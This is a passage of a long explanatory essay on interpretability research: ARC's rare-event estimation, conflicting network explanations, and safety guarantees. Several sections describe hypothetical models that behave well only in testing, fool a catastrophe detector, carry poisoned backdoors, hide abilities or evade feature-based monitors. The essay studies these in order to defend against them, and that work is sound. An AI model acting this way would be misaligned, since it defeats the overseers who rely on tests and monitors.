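All four methods beat the constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling, but even the best was far from accurate. A correction formula also improved the scores, but Wu and Hilton fitted it to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and nobody would have such data for a real catastrophe.

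When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more runs, it improved and then levelled off, but still performed worse than the search methods. They conclude that the method's independence assumption was poor. This is the same weakness as in ARC's three-condition example, but in a real, small language model.

Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop methods that don't search, because a search fails if the dangerous inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random. Developers also already search for failures and train on them, so an estimate that only repeats that search gives them no new way to make a model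 safer.

They suggest an ambitious use, which is to check whether a model behaves well only in testing. A researcher could define a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, however small, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. That chance might be tiny even for a very dangerous model. A random string would match the secret four-token phrase from the earlier example only once in 10²⁰ tries, so the estimator would have to distinguish 10⁻²⁰ from zero. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that a harmless model could never meet it by accident.

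These experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), keeps the single-token setting but proposes a new scoring rule and a method that sets a series of rising score levels, estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before, and multiplies those chances together. Nine levels with a one-in-ten chance each would give one in a billion. Each chance is conditional on reaching the previous level, so the method, unlike the three-condition estimate, doesn't assume independence.

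### Random networks, with no samples at all

ARC's clearest success so far is on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and random inputs. MLPs are networks that consist only of layers of neurons. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without ever running the network.

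If the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its own input is nearly bell-shaped. That input is also correlated with the inputs to other neurons in that layer, which add up the same outputs with different weights. The algorithm describes these inputs with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve.

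Tracking more orders makes the algorithm more accurate but requires more computation. If it tracks K orders, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n, the number of neurons per layer, grows. The paper proves that for a fixed number of layers, the best version reaches high accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments used ReLU.

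With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants started to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC made no serious effort to optimise the code.

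To test the algorithm on rare events, the researchers changed the final step so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000. A sampler would need more than six million runs to do as well. The algorithm continued to beat the alternatives until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

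The researchers also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The approach is attractive because a rare, very harmful event may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the network wouldn't learn to avoid it. A good estimate would include that event from the start.

### An open contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) runs a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on this algorithm. Contestants receive the weights of random MLPs and have to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer, using a limited number of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers say their own methods break down as networks get deeper, but they strongly expect the best algorithms to avoid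 sampling entirely.

In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in that phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant's survey of the published entries, suggests why. At this depth, small errors in the estimated averages neither grow nor fade as they pass from layer to layer, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 in networks with 4 layers to 1.3 in networks with 32. The survey can't settle which methods are best, because the leading teams had published nothing and the contestant wrote it with help from a language model.

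Using the network's structure still improved sampling. One team deduced the average activations at the sixth layer, compared them with the averages in its sample, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This made sampling about 2.4 times as efficient.

The organisers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give methods like ARC's a better chance. ARC conjectures that its method's error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, which is also the ratio in the four-layer networks on which ARC's algorithm beat sampling. The organisers still expect depth to be a challenge. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

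### Networks that have learned something

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the May 2026 result, compares that result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Training can create relationships that the current algorithm would miss. Suppose A and B are independent coin tosses, and C comes up heads exactly when A and B match. Any two of the three are independent, so averages and covariances don't reveal the connection. An estimator that tracked only those would put the chance of three heads at 1/8, but it is 1/4. Such higher-order effects are small on average in a wide random network, but a few may be large in a trained one, and there are far too many possible effects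 to track them all.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to give the estimator advice about which ones to track. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks would apply again. By late 2025, ARC had made what it called substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights, but it had no complete solution even for these networks. AlgZoo's 432-parameter network still has no adequate estimate.

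The matching sampling principle is only a claim that an explanation exists, so someone still has to find it. Cryptographic results suggest that a trained network's weights can contain structure that no efficient algorithm could detect, which is why ARC wants to watch training. In a second version of the principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm, has access to the same random choices, and builds up the explanation as the network learns. It may take about as long as training, which would roughly double the total computation. ARC considers that well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

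The estimator in this version can't check whether the explanation is true. ARC accepts this because, under the principle, estimates are accurate on average over training runs. It also argues that some facts have no short proof. For example, if training tried many candidate networks and kept a very unusual one, the explanation could include this fact, but the estimator would have to accept it without proof. A false explanation can therefore make the estimate wrong, whereas in a compact proof it can only weaken the bound. This would be awkward for an outside auditor, who would have to trust the developer's record of the training.

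### Inputs from the real world

The results on random MLPs assume that inputs are drawn from a bell curve, which has a known formula, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. How often users want help with homework, for example, can't be worked out by reasoning about the network. It has to be estimated from data, which seems to conflict with ARC's rule against trusting samples.

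One of ARC's researchers answers that training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. It should therefore be safe to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as the account of the model is mechanistic. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown centre. Estimating the centre from the samples and then deducing the model's average output for that curve is more accurate than running the samples through the model. The researcher says that ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

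The answer is reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for people who write inputs to make a model misbehave, because a sample of last month's conversations may contain nothing like what they try next.

### Harmless-looking outputs with the wrong cause

A capable model might fool the catastrophe detector. To address this risk, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output looks harmless for the usual reason. Suppose a model guards a diamond and the detector checks the camera footage. The footage normally shows the diamond because the diamond is there, but it would look the same if the model had put a photograph of it in front of the camera.

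ARC would first make the detector so robust that a model could fool it only on purpose. ARC would then build an explanation of why outputs in training usually pass, and flag any output that passes for a different reason. Training would reduce the probability that either the detector or this second check raises an alarm.

According to one of ARC's researchers, nobody has turned the plan into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models get a low loss. Unless the plan succeeds, even a perfect estimate would give only the probability of catastrophes that the detector can recognise.

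## Whether a large network has one correct full explanation

All the standards described so far assume that a full explanation exists. People who doubt this may think that several incompatible explanations would fit a network equally well, that no explanation would be much shorter than the network itself, or that "full" means nothing until someone says what the explanation is for.

One of these doubts can apply to a network without the others. A network that has memorised random phone numbers may have a single correct explanation, the list of numbers, but no short one. A tiny network that combines two yes-or-no inputs can have many explanations, all of them short.

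### Two circuits that both pass

Take an invented network with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. It should answer "true" when exactly one of them is 1, a rule that logicians call XOR. It has four neurons:

s = A + B

t = ReLU(A + B − 1)

u = ReLU(A − B)

v = ReLU(B − A)

The network adds up s − 2t + u + v and answers "true" if this score is above ½.

| A | B | s − 2t | u + v | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
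| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

One researcher removes u and v, and the network still gets all four inputs right. She concludes that it checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another removes s and t instead, and the network again gets all four right. He concludes that it checks for A without B, or B without A. Both circuits score 100%, but the explanations describe different steps in different neurons.

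Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every circuit they could make by deleting neurons and connections, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, often in more than one way. For instance, a neuron with the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as "true", but AND if only 2 does. Some choices fail because later neurons don't fit them, but the circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

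They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for neurons that matched its steps. They judged each match by interchange interventions, the swaps that should change the answer predictably. They tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Méloux and colleagues then trained networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer on various logic gates. As the networks grew, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring explanations with the fewest parts didn't narrow them to one either.

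These numbers partly reflect how lenient the tests are. The invented network produces its score by adding the results of both pairs of neurons, and each researcher left out a working pair. If they had removed their chosen circuit and checked whether the rest still worked, both explanations would have failed. Méloux and colleagues note that full causal abstraction is stricter than the score they used, because it has to account for every state of the network and justify anything it leaves out. They didn't measure how many explanations would pass that stricter test.

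It's also unclear how far the result extends to large models. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as one would expect if networks with more tasks have fewer spare neurons. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would, which seems fair.

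### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction tests an interpretation of a network using a map between the network's activations and the interpretation's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this test becomes trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task.

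The map rewrites a layer's activation as a new list of numbers. A researcher replaces some of these numbers with the values they take on another input, then reverses the map to turn the altered list back into an activation. Most researchers use a rotation as the map, which changes only the directions along which they read the activation.

An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. If every sentence produces a different activation, the map can identify the sentence from its activation, work out the value of any variable in the algorithm, and write that value wherever the researcher looks for it. After the swap, the reverse map can choose an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but only because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

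The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can, and that every layer preserves all the information about the input. It also assumes that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable in practice but acknowledge that some can fail.

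They then showed that researchers can actually find such maps. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect-object task. The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a small reversible neural network as the map, this algorithm matched the models perfectly even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. (This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.)

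The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect scores at every stage of training. Linear maps' scores followed the model's real ability much more closely. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to treat this as evidence that the model represents the variable linearly, but admit that they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, however, so they too may learn part of the task.

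Two of their results make this problem less severe. The complex map scored poorly on test sentences with names that weren't in its training data, so testing on new names would expose at least some maps that have only memorised the answers. In a different task, one algorithm scored only about 50% with every kind of map they tried, so a match that exists in theory can be hard to find.

The theorem therefore doesn't discredit earlier causal abstraction studies, most of which used linear maps. But a perfect score is informative only if the map is restricted, and someone has to choose the restriction. One option is to count the map's length in bits as part of the explanation. Researchers tried this with probes, which raise the same problem, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

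### Dictionaries that disagree

Anyone who hopes to check a list of all a model's features is assuming that there is one right list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further. They tested whether sparse autoencoders find such a set.

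One test for completeness moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructs the network's activations better, the new feature carries information that was missing. If the reconstruction gets worse, the dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. In one comparison on GPT-2 small, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the smaller dictionary's 768. Adding features without a counterpart tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing some things entirely, as well as describing others more coarsely.

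To test whether features could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from a larger dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four parts, out of 2,304 available. The "Einstein" feature, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When a language model had to choose which of five features a set of parts came from, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

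They illustrate the likely cause with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features if the dictionary represents a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine features can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". Each picture then activates one feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The features in a larger dictionary are therefore not necessarily more basic.

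The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so they aren't a complete breakdown either. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models and didn't test very large dictionaries. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist, but their results are evidence against the hope that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary will find them. Researchers are still studying the idea of indivisible features, as the title of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) indicates.

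Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its two directions were within about 45 degrees in both the encoder and the decoder.

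Two runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per dictionary, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, although features that appeared in more runs were easier to interpret on average.

The overlap between runs grew with longer training and shrank with larger dictionaries. It was also higher for autoencoders that penalise the total strength of active features, an older design, than for those that allow a fixed number of active features. Earlier studies of the older design, with smaller dictionaries, had found that runs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concluded that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible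 features.

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as the list of features the model really uses. That is good practical advice, but disagreement between two dictionaries doesn't show that no true list exists, only that they can't both be it. Agreement wouldn't prove that a list was right either, because every training run could produce the same error. For example, the sparsity penalty could lead every run to fold the "animal" feature into the "dog" feature.

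### The argument that no short explanation exists

Even a unique explanation might be too long for anyone to use. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast a network's code with its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what every line does. Training then produces millions of weights, and researchers can inspect all of them and still not know how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think that, at least so far, people need a compact description to understand something in any meaningful sense.

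Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, although people have long written instruction books for it. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that Go has a long tail of useful rules, so however many a player learns, the rest still matter a great deal.

Recognising objects may be similar because the world is full of arbitrary facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact. Experiments on compressing networks partly support this view. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers couldn't readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people couldn't understand the smaller networks either.

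Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be summarized the way temperature describes a gas, without tracking every atom. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. The same seems true of the weights in a trained network.

They therefore advise researchers to look for compactness in the training procedure, which consists of the network's design, the loss, the learning rule and the source of the data. Engineers can understand these and use them to build new networks. But a short account of the procedure leaves out too much for safety. The same code can produce a harmless model or one that misbehaves when its input contains a secret phrase, depending on the training data, and nobody could tell from the account which one they had.

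Lillicrap and Kording present their view as a conjecture. They allow that someone may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and suggest that others look for a proof that this is impossible. They would count it as a sign of success if people had a good enough language for describing networks to write a strong Go program directly, without training it. ARC did something similar on a tiny scale when it built a network by hand to find the second-largest number. That didn't give ARC a full understanding of the trained network, so being able to build a replacement is not enough for full understanding.

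### A chip that people already understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that has a known explanation, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up three video games.

First they disabled one transistor at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 stopped only one or two games when disabled. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that happened to be necessary for those games, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. In another test, some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they weren't directly involved in setting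 it. A statistical analysis of all the activity identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information.

Engineers learn a short explanation of the chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers), and fetches the next one. Each part has a known function and consists of smaller parts, down to single transistors. Someone who had only the results of the neuroscience methods might have concluded that no such explanation existed. Failure to find a short explanation is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

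The comparison is less encouraging for neural networks than it sounds. People designed the chip in separate parts, but training need not produce separate parts. The explanation of the chip is also short because it leaves out the games. The rules for how the barrels move in Donkey Kong, for example, are in a program that the chip reads from memory. A trained network's weights contain both the machinery and what it has learned, so a full explanation would have to cover both.

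### Critics and defenders of full understanding

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the compactness argument to current language models in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but they think a useful explanation would ideally fit in a person's short-term memory. They argue that if one paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They add that shortening an explanation leaves out unusual cases, where risks often arise. They would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule.

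Their point about unusual cases is the strongest part of the argument, and it fits the earlier finding that an explanation can recover nearly all of a model's loss and still miss a rare failure. It also applies to their own proposal, since a pattern across many neurons is a summary and can leave out the same cases.

Limiting the explanation to one paragraph seems too strict. Nobody can hold the whole design of an airliner in mind, but engineers understand it part by part and look up what they need. A short description also doesn't have to lead to a model that takes less compute, as AlphaZero's short training program shows.

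Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that the number of success stories in the field is rising fast. Both views can be right, because a method can succeed at particular tasks without coming close to a full explanation.

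Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-4's autoencoder, still defends the goal of full understanding. In his 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he says the aim is to "fully understand how neural networks work" and argues that this goal is not dead. He points to simpler and more faithful circuits, including those in OpenAI's models whose weights are mostly zero. He also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing, for example when debugging it. One objection is that full understanding would be very valuable but is probably impossible.

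By training models with mostly zero weights, developers may be able to produce models that have short explanations, rather than hoping that existing ones do. This answers only part of Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Sparse connections may make a model's mechanisms easier to describe, but they don't reduce the number of unrelated facts it has to store about balloons, Go or anything else.

Some critics argue that the quickest way to predict a complex system is usually to run it. Even if that's true, ruling out one outcome can be much easier than predicting all of them. A program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 will never reach 7, and nobody has to run it to know that. It isn't clear whether any harmful behaviour in a language model can be ruled out so easily, but the example shows that the amount of explanation needed depends on the question.

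### What the explanation is for

In one sense, every neural network already has a full explanation, because anyone with access can list its weights and operations. Lillicrap and Kording accept that this list is a complete description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had made a similar point, that researchers can know every connection in an artificial network, its learning rule and every training example, and still have to ask what understanding it would mean. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and whether the omission matters depends on what the explanation is for.

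*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that philosophers can help the field clarify its concepts. One relevant idea is the distinction between levels of explanation, which Jonas and Kording take from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. People can ask what problem a system solves, what steps it uses, or how its physical parts carry out those steps. Jonas and Kording also mention two practical tests of understanding: whether someone could repair the system, and whether they could replace one of its parts with an artificial one.

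For the invented XOR network, different purposes require different explanations.

| Purpose | Explanation that is enough |
|---|---|
| Predict the answer when each input is 0 or 1 | "True if the inputs differ" |
| Predict the answer when inputs can be fractions | The formula for the score and the ½ threshold |
| Stop the network from computing XOR by removing neurons | Each pair can compute XOR alone, so disable both |
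| Predict what more training will change | The formula, the training method and the new data |

The explanation in the first row is full for its own purpose but useless for the purpose in the third row. *Evaluating Explanations* treats both accuracy and simplicity as virtues. Here the first explanation is simpler, but the formula is accurate on more inputs, and neither is better in general.

Explanatory pluralism is the view in philosophy of science that several explanations can coexist. Usually the explanations don't conflict, because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. This doesn't explain away the result from Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately kept both the question and the type of simplification fixed, so their explanations did conflict.

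Interpretability researchers also disagree about purpose. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between a pragmatic camp, which works on safety tasks with measurable results, and an ambitious camp, which wants to understand networks completely from the bottom up. According to the paper, each camp has an important insight but misses something.

The pragmatic approach makes "full" easier to define, but it requires stating the explanation's purpose in advance. Part of the original appeal of listing every feature was that it might reveal dangers nobody had thought of. An explanation that is complete for predicting whether a model will help make a weapon may contain no information about whether the model manipulates its users.

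### When rival explanations agree about safety

If all the explanations that fit a network make the same predictions about its safety, it may not matter which one is correct. Méloux and colleagues mention an example from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but give the same experimental predictions, so an engineer can use either.

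Those two theories agree because physicists can translate one into the other. Explanations that have only passed the same test may disagree on inputs it didn't cover. For example, the two circuits in the XOR network both get all four original inputs right, but they might disagree if users could enter fractions.

| Inputs A and B | s and t alone | u and v alone | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 1, true | 0, false | 1, true |
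| 1 and 0.6 | 0.4, false | 0.4, false | 0.8, true |

Suppose "true" means that the model does something harmful. In the first row, a reviewer who relied on u and v would wrongly approve the input, but one who relied on s and t would object. In the second row, both reviewers would wrongly approve the input, because each circuit leaves out half of the computation and neither half alone crosses the threshold. Agreement between explanations that passed the same limited test is therefore poor evidence of safety.

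Rival explanations can also lead to wrong predictions when someone changes the network. If computing XOR were dangerous, a developer might remove s and t and expect the behaviour to stop, but u and v would still compute it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause the same problem in a real model.

The choice of explanation especially affects claims that a model lacks something. Suppose a reviewer finds no feature for deceiving users in one of the Llama dictionaries and reports that the model has none. Another run shares only 30% of its features with that dictionary, so it might well include such a feature. Combining several runs would help, but the nine Pythia runs suggest that each additional run would still add new features.

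Rival explanations can't contradict each other in this way if researchers use them only to guide valid proofs about the same network and inputs. One might lead to a guarantee of at least 70% accuracy and another to one of at least 95%. Both guarantees would be true, and a user could rely on the higher one without knowing which explanation, if either, was correct.

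## What a guarantee before deployment would need from an explanation

The proofs described so far guarantee how accurate a network is on a fixed set of inputs. A developer about to release a model would instead like to promise that it will not do some particular harm, X, once people are using it.

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers customers' emails and can look up their accounts. Each account has a secret eight-digit recovery code. The company wants to guarantee that the assistant will never reveal a code to the wrong person, and it has a good explanation of how the underlying language model works.

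### From an explanation to a promise

The company first needs a definition of "reveal" that someone can check in the model. It could forbid any email that contains the eight digits, but the assistant could then spell the digits out as words, or send one digit in each of eight emails. Under a stricter definition, the assistant reveals the code if changing the code would ever change an email it sends. This covers every possible encoding and makes the guarantee a precise claim about the computation. But it also forbids some useful emails, such as one telling a customer that they have mistyped their code.

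Most harms are harder to define than a leaked code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world outside the model, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. ARC's plan has a similar gap. It needs a mathematically defined function that scores outputs as good or bad, and one of ARC's researchers calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

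The company also has to cover the inputs that customers will send. If the assistant fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, that chance is about e⁻³, or 5%. So after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" here means about 63% confidence, and 95% would take three million miles. Even then, the bound may stop holding if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

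An explanation might do much better than testing. Suppose it shows that the assistant can't reveal a code on 999,999 of every million inputs. If the assistant receives a billion queries a day, the explanation doesn't cover up to 1,000 of them. To bring the overall bound down to one leak in a billion queries, the company has to show that fewer than one in a thousand of the uncovered inputs cause a leak, which takes only 3,000 tests with no leaks. However, it would have to sort through about three billion ordinary inputs to find 3,000 uncovered ones, unless the explanation also gave it a way to generate them.

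These figures assume that customers' inputs resemble the ones the company studied. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. If attackers can work out which inputs the explanation doesn't cover, they will send those, and the "one in a million" figure will no longer apply to the inputs the model receives.

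The company could instead detect inputs the explanation doesn't cover and hand them to a person or a simpler system, which is practical at 1,000 a day. Anthropic already uses fallbacks of this kind. When Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers block a high-risk cybersecurity or biology request, a different Claude model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But those classifiers detect dangerous subjects, and nobody has a detector for inputs on which an explanation of a language model stops being true.

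An explanation establishes what a network will do on an input only if the parts it leaves out can't change the result. Suppose the assistant could start writing a code with its next token, and the explained part of the network scores the code's first digit 25 points below the most likely token. A language model chooses its next token at random, and each point of difference makes a token less likely by a factor of e. If the unexplained part can't narrow the gap, the chance of writing the digit is at most e⁻²⁵, or one in 72 billion. If it could narrow the gap by 5 points, the chance could be as high as e⁻²⁰, or one in 485 million, and the company could no longer promise that the chance is at most one in a billion.

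The company therefore needs to know the most that the residual could do, while studies of dark matter mainly measure its typical size. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into this problem after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team could reduce the reconstruction error, but had no way to tell from a smaller error what the autoencoders could do.

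The assistant also has tools and a memory, and many copies of it run at once. Even if no single email reveals anything, one copy might save part of a code in a notes file, and another might read the file a week later and send it on. So the company has to list everything the assistant can read from and write to, and apply its definition to the whole system. Small risks also add up over a long task. If each step has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, a task with 10,000 steps could have up to a 1% chance of causing one.

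Finally, an explanation describes one set of weights, and developers often keep training a model after studying it. The programs that Gross and colleagues wrote for their compact proofs compute a valid bound for any weights, so a developer could rerun such a program after each update to see whether the guarantee had weakened. A list of labelled features provides no such check, because more training may make a label wrong without changing the list.

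### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

Roger Grosse tried to work out arguments of this kind for a future language model in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Anthropic published in 2024. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's risk policy. In Grosse's scenario, the developer can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could hide its abilities in tests and undermine the people and systems that monitor it.

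The developer therefore needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Grosse thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. He aims instead for an argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

One of his sketches relies on interpretability. The developer trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model, makes a long list of concepts related to sabotage, and looks for matching features. A weaker model, which the developer has less reason to distrust, labels the features. People then pick out the high-concern features, such as one for intending to carry out a harmful plan. If any of these becomes active while the model is in use, the session ends. If that happens more than a handful of times, the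 developer goes back to a weaker model.

This protects people only if harmful reasoning always activates one of the chosen features. To test that, the developer trains three models to be misaligned in the most plausible ways. The features must be active every time one of these models misbehaves and inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off must stop the misbehaviour. A red team that knows the procedure then tries to build a misaligned model that escapes it. The developer also never uses the features in training, because that might teach the model to avoid activating them.

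The three models are not a random sample of the ways a model can become misaligned, and Grosse doubts that misalignment that arises on its own would necessarily work like misalignment that researchers put in. Even if the sample were random, catching all three would show, with 95% confidence, only that the method misses at most 63% of the ways models become misaligned.

Grosse also considers features that the autoencoder misses hard to deal with, especially when someone has poisoned the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. In his sketch, he proposes measuring how many training examples it takes to insert a backdoor and how many the autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and a feature takes 100, the autoencoder has to see at least a tenth of the model's training data, so that it sees about 100 of the backdoor's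 examples. If the numbers were reversed, it would miss the backdoor even if it saw all the data. Grosse acknowledges that the real numbers might be impractical.

The definition of a dangerous feature is another weak point. A feature for harmful intent may be active whenever the model writes dialogue for Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Whether a feature is dangerous may also depend on the circuit it takes part in. Features may change during later training, in which case the developer has to validate the whole procedure without relying on the old features. Grosse worries that features may even change during a long conversation, so that the model could reason in a way the monitor can't detect.

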